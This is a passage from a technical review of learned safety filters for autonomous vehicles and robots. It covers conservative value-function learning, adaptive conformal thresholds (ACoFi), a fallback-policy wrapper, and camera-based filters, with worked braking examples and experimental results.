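Since the network will make errors, another approach tries to make it underestimate the true safety value, so that its errors are harmless. Suppose that wherever a function W is nonnegative, W(s) ≤ h(s), where h is the safety margin, and W(s) ≤ W(s′), where s′ is the next state under the best action. A machine that starts with W ≥ 0 can then keep W from falling, so h never drops below W. Every state with W ≥ 0 is therefore safe, even if W is far below the true safety value.

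For the car, W = d − v²/8 passes this test because it rises under full braking. With this function, the car brakes from 24.5 m at 14 m/s, 4.9 m earlier than necessary. The function d − v²/12 fails because it falls even under full braking. At 17 m and 14 m/s, its value is +0.7, although the car needs 19.6 m to stop.

Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, train a network to make W as large as possible and penalise it only when W violates the second inequality. The network's structure enforces the first inequality, up to some smoothing. During training, they search for the obstacle arrangements with the worst violations and add them to the training data. They also prove that the usual method, which trains the network to satisfy the value equation as an equality, is biased towards overestimating the value,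 which is the dangerous error. If there is no disturbance, a Lipschitz function that has the right final values and satisfies the equation almost everywhere can be above the true value but never below it.

In a simulation of a car among obstacles, they compared their network with six other methods that also handle new obstacle layouts without retraining. In nine settings with at most six obstacles near the car, theirs was the only one that never classed an unsafe state as safe and never collided. It correctly classed 97% to nearly 100% of safe states as safe. The highest collision rate of the other methods ranged from 0.6% to 14.6%. With more obstacles nearby, the network merges several into one, and it had some failures in these settings.

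For a quadrotor with ten state variables, the collision rate was between 0.004% and 0.16%. It was highest among densely packed obstacles, where the network also classified only 79% of a reference set of safe states as safe. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, because training only encourages the second inequality to hold and tests check it only at sampled points. Their model also assumes that the filter receives exact information about the car's state and the obstacles, so an engineer still has to add a margin for sensor error.

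### Thresholds that adapt during the run

Huriot and colleagues correct the threshold while the machine is running. Their method, ACoFi, uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that turns a record of past prediction errors into a safety margin for the next prediction. After each step, the filter compares the value Q that it predicted with the target that it can now compute from the next observation. It stores the shortfall, which is the amount by which the prediction was too high. The margin q is a high quantile of the stored shortfalls, and the filter accepts the next proposed action only if

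Q ≥ q + γθ + (1 − γ)h,

where θ is the safety threshold chosen by the designer.

The filter also adjusts which quantile it uses. If the designer accepts misses in 20% of steps and sets the learning rate to 0.05, a miss lowers the permitted error rate by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. After several misses in a row, the permitted error rate can fall so low that the filter switches to the backup regardless of the predicted value.

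The long-run share of misses then approaches 20%. Over T steps it differs from 20% by at most 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points in 1,000 steps. This guarantee holds however the conditions change, but only as an average over time. The misses can all occur when the machine is near an obstacle, where one miss can be enough for a crash. The guarantee also applies to the network's own estimate of the next state's value, not the true value. If the network overestimates the values of two successive states by the same amount, the filter measures almost no error.

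In one experiment, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. The table gives the average number of steps with a negative learned safety value and the number of goals reached, both over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Controller | Steps with a negative value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 20% misses accepted | 36 | 1.20 |
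| ACoFi, 10% misses accepted | 20 | 0.80 |

The adaptive threshold led to far fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one, and the car reached nearly the same number of goals. But both filters reduced the number of goals reached by about four fifths, and the count of unsafe steps relies on the same learned value that the filter uses and does not measure collisions.

### Relying on a trusted fallback

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) derives its guarantee from a second controller instead of the critic. Its CALF-Wrapper combines a trained policy with a fallback policy that provably brings the machine to a goal region and keeps it there, though possibly slowly. At each step, the wrapper evaluates the critic once, draws a random number and makes a few comparisons to choose between the two policies. Under the paper's assumptions, the combined controller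 keeps the fallback's ability to reach the goal, and the theory also bounds the probable arrival time and the largest distance from the goal. In four simulated tasks, the wrapper reached the goal in every observed run.

The wrapper needs no model of the machine and no further training. However, Malaniya and colleagues state that it neither detects nor prevents constraint violations, so a car could reach its destination but hit something on the way. The wrapper therefore complements a safety filter but does not replace it.

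Sensor error can also make the fallback policy fail. In the earlier example of a sensor that reads 0.2 too low, the policy u = −0.2x fails, while under u = −0.794x the state settles at about 0.27. If the goal region extends 0.3 from zero, only the second policy could serve as a fallback, and an engineer has to prove that it works with the sensor error included.

### Filters that work from camera images

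A safety filter that relies on a camera does not measure the state directly. Huriot and colleagues use an encoder to turn each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and compute the safety value from that list. They point out that one latent state can correspond to several true states, and that the learned value is not necessarily that of the worst one.

A single image of a wall 20 m ahead, for example, shows the distance but not the car's speed. If 10 m/s and 16 m/s are equally common in the training data, the true safety values are 10 and −5.6. A network that fits both by regression returns the average, 2.2, and the filter lets the faster car drive on. Huriot and colleagues' encoder reduces this problem by combining each image with the previous latent state, so it can infer motion.

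Memory does not help with an obstacle that has never been in view, and prediction errors appear only once something unexpected enters the image, when the car may be too close to stop. Some image-based filters also learn the failure set, using a classifier that marks latent states as failures. If the classifier misses a type of obstacle, the safety value does not account for it either. ACoFi's threshold cannot correct this, because it compares the network's predictions with targets from the same classifier.

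In both of their experiments, Huriot and colleagues trained the value function with the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which the simulator supplied. A real robot would need another source for these labels. When they changed the test conditions, they disturbed the car's speed and steering but not the images, so the results do not show how well the filter works with glare, dirt on the lens or darkness.

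Huriot and colleagues describe an alternative, UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy proposed in 2025. It estimates how unfamiliar each latent state is and adds the unfamiliar ones to the failure set before learning the value function. The filter then avoids situations where its predictions are unreliable, but Huriot and colleagues object that it can also keep the machine out of unfamiliar states that are safe.

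A designer can account for hidden obstacles only by making an assumption about them. For stationary obstacles, the most cautious assumption is that one stands just beyond the visible stretch of road. In V = d − v²/10, d is then the distance the camera can see. With 20 m of clear view, the car has to stay below 14.1 m/s. If fog cuts the view to 5 m, the limit drops to 7.1 m/s.
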